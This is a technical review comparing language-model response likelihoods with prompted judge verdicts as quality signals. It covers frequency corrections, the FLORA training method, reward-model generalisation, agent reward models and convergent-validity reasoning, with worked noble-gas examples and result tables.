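The left side is the odds of a Yes verdict. The right side is r times the ratio of the answer's probability when someone asks for a correct answer to its probability when someone asks for an incorrect one.

For example, suppose the agent is 80% sure that oganesson is a noble gas. If it is one, the agent names it 1% of the time when asked for a noble gas. If it is not, the agent names it 2% of the time when asked for something else. Then p_G is 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, p_W is 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, and their ratio is 2. Multiplying by r = 0.02/0.01 = 2 gives odds of 4, which matches the agent's 80% confidence. Ignoring r would give odds of 2, or a probability of 67%.

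### The role of r

The equation is an identity. Given the definitions of a and b, r equals the verdict odds divided by p_G/p_W, so the equation holds for any values of the three probabilities. No experiment could contradict it, and it yields predictions only when combined with a claim about r.

The ratio r can be far below 1 when a question has few right answers and many wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues assume that r is close to 1 because a common phrase is likely to come up whether the agent offers it as a right answer or a wrong one, which should make a and b similar. But there are only seven noble gases and an almost unlimited number of other things. An agent might name helium 40% of the time when choosing among noble gases. If it classed helium as something else, helium would be one of a vast number of wrong answers and might come up once in a thousand times. In that case r would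 be 0.001/0.4, or 0.0025.

For ranking answers, r does not have to be close to 1. Taking logarithms gives

verdict log-odds = log p_G(y) − log p_W(y) + log r.

If r is the same for every answer to a question, log r adds a constant to each answer's score, which changes neither their order nor the within-prompt correlation. An r far from 1 causes problems only if a developer compares answers to different questions or uses zero as the threshold between Yes and No.

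Ranking therefore depends on r being roughly constant within a prompt, a weaker assumption that can still fail. A model asked for an incorrect noble gas may favour a tempting mistake like "oxygen" over an unrelated word like "bicycle", which would give oxygen a higher r than other answers. Rodriguez and colleagues say r is intractable to estimate even in relatively simple examples, so they could not check how much it varies.

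### Correcting the noble-gas ranking

Without r, the equation suggests a frequency-corrected score, log p_G(y) − log p_W(y). Rodriguez and colleagues estimate p_W in two ways. For the negative-prompt correction, they ask the model for an incorrect answer and measure the probability of y as the reply. For the unconditional correction, which takes less compute, they use the probability of y with no question before it.

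The unconditional correction closely resembles one that Holtzman and colleagues proposed in 2021. They found that a model's estimates for a text without context "vary wildly", so they kept a short piece of the original prompt, such as the word "because".

Here is the unconditional correction for the noble-gas answers, with invented log-probabilities for each word without a question.

| Answer | Response likelihood | General log-probability | Corrected score | Verdict log-odds |
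|---|---|---|---|---|
| argon | −1.2 | −12 | 10.8 | 5.5 |
| xenon | −2.8 | −13 | 10.2 | 4.5 |
| helium | −0.9 | −11 | 10.1 | 5.0 |
| oganesson | −9.0 | −18 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| oxygen | −3.5 | −8 | 4.5 | −3.0 |
| sodium | −6.5 | −10 | 3.5 | −4.5 |

The correction moves oganesson from last place to fourth, above both wrong answers. Oganesson is a rare word, but the question makes it about 8,100 times as likely as it is in general, compared with about 90 times for oxygen. The corrected score and the verdict log-odds now disagree only about the order of xenon and helium, so Kendall's tau rises from 0.60 to 0.87. Pearson's r rises from 0.52 to 0.99.

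The example also shows that r need not be close to 1. Subtracting the corrected scores from the log-odds gives values of log r between −8.0 and −5.1, so r is always below 0.01. The correction works because log r varies much less than the scores of right and wrong answers.

Corrected scores depend heavily on the general log-probabilities. If the model's estimate for oganesson were −13 instead of −18, oganesson's corrected score would be 4.0, below oxygen's. Rare answers need the correction most, but a model has seen little text from which to learn how rare they are.

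### The effect on untrained models

Rodriguez and colleagues tested both corrections on three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), writing Python functions (HumanEval), and naming examples of a category. They used Gemma 4 31B for coding and Gemma 2 9B for the other two tasks. The table gives the within-prompt Pearson correlation between each likelihood score and the verdict log-odds, before any training. It also gives AUROC, the chance that a correct response has a higher likelihood score than an incorrect one.

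| Task | r: uncorrected | r: unconditional | r: negative prompt | AUROC: uncorrected | AUROC: unconditional | AUROC: negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.163 | 0.440 | 0.253 | 0.575 | 0.810 | 0.645 |
| Coding | 0.341 | 0.224 | 0.385 | 0.657 | 0.729 | 0.711 |
| Categories | 0.315 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.669 | 0.777 | 0.812 |

Part of the apparent disagreement between probabilities and verdicts is due to word frequency, and the unconditional correction removes that part without any change to the model. For one request, the email with ten placeholders, the correction raised the correlation from −0.24 to 0.64.

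The unconditional correction lowered the correlation on coding from 0.341 to 0.224, although Rodriguez and colleagues write that both corrections improved both measures on all tasks. AUROC rose at the same time. This can happen because AUROC depends only on whether correct solutions outrank incorrect ones, while the correlation also depends on the order within each group. The correction may have made that order agree less with the verdicts.

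The design of the coding test also favours frequency correction. Rodriguez and colleagues made every correct solution less likely by writing its variable names in capital letters. The capitals are unrelated to quality, and a correction for unusual wording can undo some of their effect on likelihood.

Neither correction was consistently better. The unconditional correction was clearly better on instructions, the negative prompt was clearly better on coding, and their correlations were close on categories. The negative prompt is closer to the theory's p_W, but chat models are rarely trained to produce wrong answers on request.

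### When the correction removes useful information

Frequency correction can lower accuracy when the wording itself is evidence of quality. Holtzman and colleagues tested GPT-3 on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best ending for a passage. Another model wrote the wrong endings, which are often on topic but strange even when read alone. The largest GPT-3 chose correctly 77.2% of the time by mean log-probability but 53.5% with the correction, which largely cancels the penalty for strange wording. On OpenBookQA's science questions, however, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2% with plain probability to 58.0%.

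Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that after the correction, different wordings of an answer no longer compete for probability, but different questions compete for the same answer. An answer that fits many questions has a high general probability, so its corrected score is lower for each of them. This is why helium falls below xenon in the example. In their experiments, the correction always helped when the prompt did not show the answer options. It generally lowered accuracy for the strongest models, which did best when they saw the options. The experiments covered only multiple-choice questions and models from 2022, but the result is a reason to test the correction on each new task.

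### Training likelihoods to follow verdicts

Rodriguez and colleagues also used the corrected score to train models. Their method is called FLORA, short for Frequency-corrected Learning of Ordered Rank Alignment. It takes two responses to the same prompt whose verdict probabilities differ by more than a set margin. If y⁺ is the one with the better verdict and s is the corrected score, the main part of the loss is

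−log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)),

where σ is the logistic function. This adjusts the likelihoods to match the verdicts, whereas the earlier method RankAlign mainly did the opposite.

Without the correction, training would push the model to write a rare word more often than a very common one. The judge ranks oganesson above oxygen, but oganesson's uncorrected log-probability is 5.5 lower, which gives a loss of 5.5. With the correction, oganesson's score is 4.5 higher than oxygen's and the loss is only 0.01.

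For responses with known labels, two further terms raise the likelihood of correct responses and of correct verdicts. FLORA also drops labelled responses when the preference term would have the wrong effect, such as making a correct answer less likely.

The table gives the correlations after training, on prompts the models had not seen. Rodriguez and colleagues applied a frequency correction to every method's scores, including the untrained model's, so the differences come from training.

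| Task | Model | Untrained | RankAlign | FLORA, unconditional | FLORA, negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Gemma 2 9B | 0.355 | 0.299 | 0.628 | 0.344 |
| Instructions | Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.215 | 0.328 | 0.433 | 0.447 |
| Coding | Gemma 4 31B | 0.224 | 0.409 | 0.668 | 0.763 |
| Coding | Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.304 | 0.695 | 0.589 | 0.685 |
| Categories | Gemma 2 9B | 0.480 | 0.752 | 0.738 | 0.722 |
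| Categories | Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.429 | 0.704 | 0.694 | 0.694 |

FLORA had the highest correlation in three of the six settings, and RankAlign was slightly ahead in the other three. The first untrained figure is lower than the 0.440 reported above for the same model and task, probably because it covers only the 20 test prompts.

The choice of correction can determine whether training helps or hurts. On instructions, training Gemma with the negative prompt lowered its AUROC from 0.782 to 0.608, while the unconditional version raised it to 0.851. A developer who doesn't know which version suits a task can expect smaller gains than the best column shows.

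Most of the improvement on instructions and categories did not depend on using the correction during training. When Rodriguez and colleagues removed it from the loss but kept it for evaluation, the correlation fell only from 0.628 to 0.611 on instructions and from 0.738 to 0.731 on categories, but it fell from 0.763 to 0.602 on coding. The coding results need some caution, because a model trained on solutions in which capital letters mark the correct ones can learn to reward the capitals.

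### Verdict accuracy and remaining limits

Closer agreement is of little use if the verdicts get worse, as they did when RankAlign training left Llama Instruct rejecting every correct trivia answer. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore measured how often the verdicts matched the labels before and after FLORA training. With the better of the two versions, verdict accuracy rose from 59.7% to 67.5% on instructions for Gemma 2 and from 71.4% to 88.3% on coding for Gemma 4. Both versions also improved Qwen's verdicts on these two tasks.

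On categories, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.5 points, although a figure caption describes the verdicts as preserved or improved in every setting. These losses are within the standard errors, so they may be due to chance. The gains may not come from agreement, because FLORA also trains directly on correct verdicts. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of labels raised Qwen's accuracy on coding from 65.3% to 78.6%, slightly more than either version of FLORA.

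Rodriguez and colleagues tested only tasks on which the model judges responses better than it generates them, and they excluded models whose verdicts didn't distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones well enough. They also treated every response as either correct or incorrect, which works better for code that can be unit tested than for essays.

They scored fixed sets of responses and did not show that the trained models' most likely answers are any better. A good corrected ranking does not guarantee that they are. In the noble-gas example, the corrected score ranks oganesson well above oxygen, but the model would still answer "oxygen" far more often than "oganesson".

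## Which route comes closer to human preferences and correct answers?

Which route comes closer depends on the kind of comparison and on whether the model has been trained on preference pairs. In experiments with small language models, response likelihood matched human preferences better than a one-word prompted judgement on chat responses, but not on mathematics or on pairs where the worse response looks more polished. After training on preference pairs, rewards based on an answer's own probability generalise poorly to new wording, while verdict probabilities generalise better.

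### The endogenous reward against three judges

Li and colleagues extract an endogenous reward from a model's logits without further training. They tested it on RM-Bench, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, against three judges built from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One judge labels a single response Yes or No, one compares two responses and outputs whether the second is better, and one rates a response from 1 to 10. The table shows accuracy in per cent and also includes Skywork 8B, a reward model with a trained scoring layer.

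| Pairs | Endogenous reward | Yes/No judge | Comparison judge | Rating judge | Skywork 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 84.7 | 60.1 | 55.1 | 42.7 | 69.5 |
| Maths | 56.7 | 58.5 | 50.8 | 29.8 | 60.6 |
| Code | 53.2 | 36.8 | 50.6 | 15.5 | 54.5 |
| Safety | 91.2 | 86.4 | 80.4 | 75.5 | 95.7 |
| Easy | 86.9 | 70.7 | 70.3 | 57.7 | 89.0 |
| Normal | 74.4 | 65.3 | 62.3 | 43.8 | 74.7 |
| Hard | 49.4 | 57.8 | 51.7 | 57.7 | 46.6 |
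| Overall | 70.2 | 64.6 | 61.4 | 44.2 | 70.1 |

The endogenous reward has its largest lead on chat, where it beats the Yes/No judge by 24.6 points. The Yes/No judge is slightly ahead on mathematics and also leads on the Hard pairs, in which the worse response is longer or better formatted. The endogenous reward's accuracy falls by 37.5 points from Easy to Hard pairs, compared with 12.9 for the Yes/No judge, so it seems to depend much more on style. Skywork has the same weakness. The rating judge's Hard score is probably a misprint, since it equals the Easy score, while the overall accuracy of 44.2% implies a Hard score of about 31%.

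These judges were weak. The prompts allowed only a single word or number, with no reasoning, and the comparison prompt favoured the first response by telling the judge to answer No if the two were equally good. The rating judge's accuracy on code was 15.5%, far worse than guessing, most likely because it often gave both responses the same rating and each tie counted as an error. Expected ratings would have broken most of those ties.

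The tie with Skywork is also uncertain, because the overall figures for the trained models weight the four subjects equally, while those for the endogenous reward and the judges do not. With equal subject weights, the endogenous reward rises to 71.5% and the Yes/No judge falls to 60.5%. But the endogenous reward's lead of about one point could depend on the token weights, which Li and colleagues set differently on RM-Bench than in their other experiments. Their template also puts the response inside the user's message, so the reward measures how predictable the text is there, which is not quite the probability that the assistant would write it.

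On Multifaceted-Bench, where each prompt comes with a user's particular preferences, the endogenous reward averaged 59.3%, compared with 56.9% for the comparison judge, 47.7% for the Yes/No judge and 34.4% for the rating judge. The endogenous reward's lead over the best judge ranged from 0.3 points on questions from UltraFeedback to 6.9 points on those from Chatbot Arena.

Another test shows that instructions strongly affect the endogenous reward. It used preference pairs from four professional fields, with a system prompt for each field. On the academic pairs, accuracy was 76.9% with the academic prompt and 30.4% with the entertainment prompt.

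Li and colleagues also used the reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. They compared it only with the original model, not with one trained on a judge's scores, so the experiment doesn't show which route gives the better training signal. Some of the gain may come from tidier output. In their sample problem, the original model wrote Python code, invented its results and never finished, while the trained model gave a short, correct solution.

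### Reward models trained on preference pairs

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared three ways to train a language model as a reward model: adding a scoring layer, using the implicit reward, and using the probability of "Yes" after a question about whether the answer is correct. They applied each method to the same six models, which have 1 to 8 billion parameters, and trained on the same pairs, either 2,000 from UltraFeedback or 1,000 from RewardMATH, a set of mathematics solutions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

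| Training pairs | Test pairs | Scoring layer | Probability of Yes | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 66.6 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1 | 61.6 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
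| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 56.3 | 51.7 |

After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward was the least accurate on new pairs from the same dataset and on reworded pairs. It was the most accurate on mathematics and code, by about ten points. Most of that lead comes from RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where it scored 73.7% and the scoring layer scored 51.3%. On RewardMATH, both scored 59%.

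After mathematics training, the implicit reward was as accurate as the others on RewardMATH, but only 51.5% accurate on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, compared with 73.7% after chat training. The scoring layer and the probability of "Yes" generalised well from one set of mathematics pairs to another, but the implicit reward did not.

Each test set had only 200 pairs, so differences of two or three points mean little. The gaps on reworded responses are larger and recur across the models.

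### Why new wording causes trouble

Razin and colleagues explain the weakness with a simplified case in which every answer is one token and training doesn't change the model's internal states. Suppose the preference pair for the noble-gas question has helium as the chosen answer and oxygen as the rejected one. A small training step then raises helium's logit and lowers oxygen's by the same amount, which we can call one unit.

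No other logit changes, but the probabilities must still add up to one. Each answer's log-probability therefore changes by its logit change minus the probability-weighted average change. Helium has a probability of 0.41 and oxygen 0.03, so the average is 0.41 − 0.03 = 0.38. Helium's log-probability rises by 0.62, oxygen's falls by 1.38, and every other answer's falls by 0.38. The log-probabilities of argon and sodium fall equally, although only argon is correct. Training does not help the implicit reward rank answers that were not in the training data, so its accuracy on them stays at 50%.

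A scoring layer changes differently. For a new answer with internal state h, one training step changes the reward in proportion to

⟨h, h_chosen − h_rejected⟩,

where the brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two states point in similar directions. If the state for argon resembles that for helium more than that for oxygen, argon's reward rises. The probability of "Yes" works similarly, because the scored word is always the same and the answers differ only in the internal states they produce.

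Normal training also changes the internal states, so an implicit reward can learn something about new words. To test how much, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. For example, "A truthful reply is yes" was a chosen response and "My judgement: no" a rejected one. All the reward models ranked responses like these perfectly. They were then tested on pairs with new wording, such as "My response would be certainly" over "I lean toward nope". The scoring layer and the probability of "Yes" still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward ranked only 2% correctly.

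That is far below chance, so the implicit reward must have learned a misleading cue. The first word is a likely candidate, because some of the rejected training responses began with "My", as did the reworded agreement.

Razin and colleagues found evidence against another possible explanation, which is that an implicit reward has to learn to write correct answers, and that this can be harder than recognising them. They used graphs of ten points, where the task is to find a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward identified the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the scoring layer, yet the same model wrote no valid routes. A score based on an answer's probability can therefore identify a correct answer that the model would almost never write.

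### How both findings can hold

Li and colleagues compare a finished model's likelihoods with quick judgements from the same model, while Razin and colleagues compare ways of learning from new preference pairs.

The likelihood scores also contain different information. An implicit reward starts at zero for every answer because the trained model and the reference model are initially identical, so all its information about quality comes from a few thousand training pairs. The endogenous reward draws on all of the model's earlier training, which for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct includes training as a chat assistant.

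However, Razin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they left out the reference model and trained the plain log-probability of the response, so subtracting the reference model is not the whole problem. Preference training seems to tie the reward to particular words. Li and colleagues' table fits this account, since the weakest of its four trained reward models, at 63.8%, is Tulu 2 13B, which was trained with DPO. But that model also differs from the others in size and training data.

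Neither paper tests how paraphrasing affects likelihood scores from a model without preference training. Paraphrasing probably does change them, since such a model already assigns different probabilities to "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction".

### Correlations with human ratings

Preference pairs show only which of two answers is better. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) compared models' scores with human ratings on 34 criteria, using eight datasets of summaries, dialogue, stories and solutions to problems. They computed each answer's perplexity, which ranks answers by mean log-probability. They also used three prompts to get ratings from 1 to 5 from the models: one asked about general quality, one named a criterion and one gave a full rubric. The table gives the average Pearson correlation with the human ratings.

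| Model | Perplexity | General prompt | Named criterion | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |
| Prometheus 2 | 0.333 | – | – | 0.266 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |

These models are old, but comparing methods within each one is still useful. Perplexity did better than the full rubric for Mistral and Prometheus and worse for the other three open models. The choice of judge mattered more than the prompt, since GPT-4 Turbo with the vaguest prompt beat every open model with any method.

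The correlations behind these averages differ widely between criteria. For readability, the correlation was 0.73 with perplexity and between 0.26 and 0.34 with the prompts. For fluency, it was 0.43 with perplexity and 0.31 with the prompts. The prompts did better on naturalness, with at least 0.45 compared with 0.27 for perplexity. Perplexity was nearly useless for groundedness, with a correlation of at most 0.11, while prompting the same models gave between 0.10 and 0.30. This may be because a fluent reply can be very predictable even when it ignores the facts it was supposed to use.

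Murugadoss and colleagues report that perplexity did better on content criteria overall, with an average correlation of 0.51 against 0.44 for prompting. For harmlessness, one of these criteria, perplexity has a correlation of 1.000. Correlations with human ratings are almost never perfect, but any two data points that differ on both measures correlate perfectly, so this figure probably rests on very few answers. The other six content criteria they list average 0.47 for perplexity and between 0.42 and 0.45 for the three prompts.

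GPT-4's ratings of logical correctness correlated at 0.68 with human ratings, about twice the correlation for Llama 3 70B. The weaker judges gave high ratings to wrong solutions, and a longer rubric does little to help a judge that can't identify correct solutions.

### Answers that people rate about equally

Many requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", have no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used 50 open-ended prompts of this kind. They had 25 people rate each of 15 responses per prompt, which gave 18,750 ratings, and collected another 12,500 judgements on pairs of responses. They compared the average ratings with perplexity from 56 language models, scores from six reward models and ratings from four prompted judges.

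Jiang and colleagues found that all three kinds of score correlated less with human ratings among responses of similar quality and among responses on which the annotators disagreed. They conclude that the scores are poorly calibrated for such responses, perhaps because developers train models mostly on clearer cases.

Some of this drop would occur even if the score were as accurate as before, because keeping only responses with similar human ratings leaves less variation to predict. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.50 with human ratings over all responses. If the selection halves the standard deviation of the ratings and the noise stays the same, the correlation falls to about 0.28. Selecting responses that people disagree about has a similar effect. An average rating near 1 or 5 is possible only if most people agree, so contested responses have averages closer to the middle.

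Whatever the reason for the low correlation, the result still matters for choosing among several good responses, where the real differences are small. It gives no reason to prefer likelihoods or judges, since the correlation was low for both.

### Choosing among an agent's attempts

Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, tested reward models on agents, which are language models that act in an environment over many steps. The nine tasks include online shopping, household chores in a simulated home, text games and using software tools. An agent based on Llama 3 8B made five attempts at each task, and a reward model or judge of the same size chose one. The researchers trained a scoring layer and an implicit reward on three of the tasks, while the judge just read the attempts and picked the best.

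The table gives average task scores. The first two columns weight every task equally, while the overall figures weight tasks by the number of test cases.

| Method | Three training tasks | Six new tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring layer | 60.1 | 56.7 | 61.5 |
| Implicit reward | 52.6 | 49.3 | 54.7 |
| Prompted judge | 48.0 | 49.8 | 52.1 |
| One greedy attempt | 52.5 | 47.0 | 52.7 |

The implicit reward's overall lead over the judge comes from the tasks it was trained on. On the new tasks the two perform almost equally well, and the judge does better on the maze and on both tool tasks. Xia and colleagues suggest that judges do better on simpler tasks with fewer possible actions.

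The scoring layer is clearly ahead, but it was also trained on more informative data. Xia and colleagues estimated the value of intermediate steps by exploring many continuations from each one, whereas they trained the implicit reward only on complete attempts and their final scores. The gap therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring layer.

The greedy attempt is also an imperfect baseline for the judge. The five attempts were sampled with some randomness, and a random sample may be worse than the greedy attempt. Comparing the judge's choice with a random pick from the five would better measure how much the judge adds.

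On one planning game, the scoring layer's results kept improving as the number of candidates grew, while the implicit reward's results eventually declined. The judge improved little, partly because the prompt became too long and the software cut off some of the text.

### The probability of a known answer

Some training methods avoid the question of whether a probable answer is a good one by scoring a reference answer that is already known to be correct. The model reads a question x and writes some reasoning z. The software then computes the log-probability of the reference answer y* after that reasoning:

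reward = log p(y* | x, z).

This method uses response likelihood to score the reasoning. Every attempt at a given question is scored on the same reference words, so differences in the length or rarity of the answer can't affect the ranking, as they can when a model scores its own answer.

The method needs a good reference answer and works best when only one answer is correct. If the reference for the noble-gas question is "helium", reasoning that leads to "argon" gets a low reward, although argon is also correct. The same problem occurs when a correct answer is worded differently from the reference.

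The reward can use the probability or its logarithm, and the choice matters a great deal for long answers. If better reasoning raises the probability of every token in a 50-token reference answer from 0.5 to 0.6, the log-probability rises from −34.7 to −25.5, a clear improvement. The probability of the whole answer rises from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹¹, so a reward that uses it is practically zero in both cases.

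*RLPR* (2025) avoids these tiny numbers by averaging the probabilities of the reference tokens, which gives 0.5 and 0.6 in this example. It also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, so that easy answers don't get a high reward just for being easy. An average of probabilities is less sensitive to a single unlikely token than a summed log-probability. If one of the 50 tokens goes from a probability of 0.001 to 0.1, the average rises by only 0.002, but the summed log-probability rises by 4.6. Averaging therefore reduces the effect of an odd choice of words in the reference, but it can also give too little weight to the one token that matters, such as the final digit of a number.

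*RLPR* reports gains in mathematics and general reasoning for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. It scored 1.6 points higher on average across seven benchmarks than General-Reasoner, which trains a separate model to check answers. This is evidence that a likelihood can replace a checker when a reference answer is available.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (February 2026) also covers raw probability, which failed on long answers because it was too close to zero to guide training. Log-probability was the only reward in that comparison that worked well in every setting. On mathematics, it matched or beat a simple reward for correct answers. On long answers it did only about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, so the extra work of reinforcement learning brought little benefit.

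### Results by type of task

In the table's comparisons, the likelihood-based score and the prompted judgement came from the same models or the same starting models. The exceptions are the results for the two criteria from Murugadoss and colleagues, which are averages over several models.

| Task | Likelihood-based score | Prompted judgement | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat responses | 84.7% | 60.1% | Li and colleagues |
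| Mathematics solutions | 56.7% | 58.5% | Li and colleagues |
| Pairs with a more polished wrong response | 49.4% | 57.8% | Li and colleagues |
| Readability | r = 0.73 | r = 0.26 to 0.34 | Murugadoss and colleagues |
| Naturalness | r = 0.27 | r = 0.45 to 0.47 | Murugadoss and colleagues |
| Reworded chat responses, after chat training | 60.2% | 66.6% | Razin and colleagues |
| Maths and code, after chat training | 72.0% | 61.6% | Razin and colleagues |
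| New agent tasks | 49.3 | 49.8 | Xia and colleagues |

Likelihood does well where good answers are typical, as with readable prose, but worse where a bad answer can look typical, for example because it is well formatted or ignores the source it should have used. Neither route is clearly better in mathematics, where the untrained scores are nearly equal and the results after training depend heavily on the training pairs.

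Most of the judges in the table had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the judges on RM-Bench could not reason before giving a verdict. Much stronger judges now exist, but many are closed models whose response likelihoods outsiders can't compute. A fair test would let a large open model reason about each answer, then compare its verdicts with its likelihoods, with and without a frequency correction.

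## What does agreement between the routes show?

If response likelihood and a prompted judgement agree more than chance would predict, something must be influencing both. It may be the model's knowledge of which answers are good, or a bias that raises both scores, such as a preference for familiar phrasing. The correlation between the scores can't distinguish these explanations.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

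Psychologists have a similar problem when they measure traits they cannot observe directly, such as honesty. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) argued that researchers should measure a trait with at least two different methods. If the results agree, the measures have convergent validity. Two very different methods are unlikely to have the same flaws, so the trait is the most plausible reason for the agreement.

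This reasoning partly supports using agreement between the two routes as evidence. Response likelihood penalises rare wording, and a Yes/No judge may output Yes too readily, but neither flaw necessarily affects the other score. If the flaws are separate, an answer that scores well on both routes is a safer choice than one that scores well on only one.

Campbell and Fiske treated independence as a matter of degree. They described reliability as agreement between two nearly identical methods, and validity as agreement between two methods that are as different as possible. Comparing a verdict probability with a written verdict from the same prompt is close to a test of reliability. Comparing a verdict with response likelihood is closer to a test of validity, and comparing a verdict with a human label is closer still.

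A highly reliable judge can still judge badly. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that two judges in production use had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 and also a severe position bias.

Measures also need discriminant validity, meaning they should not correlate too strongly with measures of other traits. Campbell and Fiske illustrated this with 1934 data on schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only at 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings apparently reflected the rating method, perhaps a general impression of each child, much more than courtesy.

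A multitrait-multimethod matrix shows both convergent and discriminant validity. This one uses invented correlations for two traits, correctness and elegance. For each trait, the likelihood score comes from a prompt that asks for an answer with that trait, and the verdict comes from a prompt that asks whether the answer has it.

| | Likelihood: correct | Likelihood: elegant | Verdict: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
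| Likelihood: elegant | 0.85 | | |
| Verdict: correct | 0.45 | 0.43 | |
| Verdict: elegant | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

The correlations between matching traits, 0.45 and 0.48, suggest convergent validity. But the likelihood of an answer after a request for elegance correlates with the correctness verdict almost as strongly (0.43), so little of the agreement is specific to correctness. The two likelihood scores also correlate much more strongly with each other than with the verdicts, which suggests that the method strongly affects the scores.

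Most comparisons of response likelihood and prompted judgements measure only one trait. Campbell and Fiske warned that a single correlation between two methods tends to hide weaknesses in the measures.

Their guidelines use raw correlations, which include measurement error, and offer no significance tests. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, and propose estimating correlations with the error removed and testing the differences formally. They also emphasise that trait and method are often hard to tell apart. Length, for example, is irrelevant to whether an answer is correct, but it affects the answer's quality if the user asked for one sentence.

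### Agreement from a shared bias

The main objection to treating agreement as evidence is that both scores come from the same weights. If a model has wrongly learned from its training text that nitrogen is a noble gas, it will probably name nitrogen when asked for a noble gas and endorse that answer when asked to judge it. The two scores then agree because of the same mistake.

A simple calculation shows how much agreement a shared bias can produce. Suppose each score is the sum of three unrelated parts: the answer's quality, a bias that affects both scores, and noise that affects only that score. If quality accounts for a share q of each score's variance and the bias for a share b, the correlation between the scores is q + b, and each score's correlation with quality is √q.

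| Quality (q) | Shared bias (b) | Separate noise | Correlation between scores | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.77 |

If two scores share only a bias, and that bias accounts for 60% of the variance in each, they correlate at 0.60 even though neither contains any information about quality. Someone who sees only the correlation can't tell which row applies.

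Averaging the two scores would halve the variance of the noise but leave the shared part, including the bias, unchanged. If the scores contain no information about quality, the bias's share of the variance would rise from 60% to 75%.

### Accuracy on pairs where the routes agree

A shared bias also makes agreement on preference pairs less informative. Suppose each route picks the better answer in 70% of pairs. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. They therefore agree on 58% of pairs and are right on 84% of those.

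Now suppose they agree on 80% of pairs, while each is still right on 70%. They must split the remaining 20% evenly, with each right on 10%. That leaves 60% of pairs on which both are right and 20% on which both are wrong, so they are right on only 75% of the pairs where they agree. In general,

accuracy on agreed pairs = 1/2 + (p − 1/2)/A,

where p is the average accuracy of the two routes and A is the share of pairs on which they agree. If p stays the same and is above one half, more frequent agreement means that each case of agreement is weaker evidence. When the routes agree on every pair, the second adds nothing and the accuracy is back to 70%.

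Zhou and colleagues found that, on RewardBench, the implicit reward and the prompted judge were more accurate on pairs where they agreed than either was across all pairs. Some of this gain follows from arithmetic. If the two routes' average accuracy is above one half and they sometimes disagree, their accuracy on the pairs they agree on must be higher than that average, even if they share many errors.

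### Do judges overrate probable text?

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested directly for a shared bias. They put the judge's expected rating and the human rating of each text on a common scale, subtracted the human rating from the judge's, and computed Spearman's rho between this difference and the text's log-probability. A positive correlation means that the judge overrates probable texts relative to human ratings. Subtracting the human rating matters because probable text is often better, and a good judge should rate it higher.

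The judges, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, rated sentences written from structured data and corrections of grammatical errors.

| Task and criterion | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from data: relevance | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Sentences from data: coverage | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Sentences from data: correctness | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Sentences from data: structure | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Sentences from data: fluency | 0.26 | 0.20 |
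| Sentences from data: overall | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Grammar corrections: overall | 0.43 | 0.21 |

Both judges overrated probable text on every criterion. The bias was smaller for fluency than for relevance and coverage, which depend on how well the sentence matches the data.

GPT-3.5 did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate likelihoods, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama's likelihoods for both judges. This means that GPT-3.5's errors followed Llama's likelihoods more closely than Llama's own errors did. The two routes can therefore share a bias even when they use different models, perhaps because models trained on similar text learn similar patterns.

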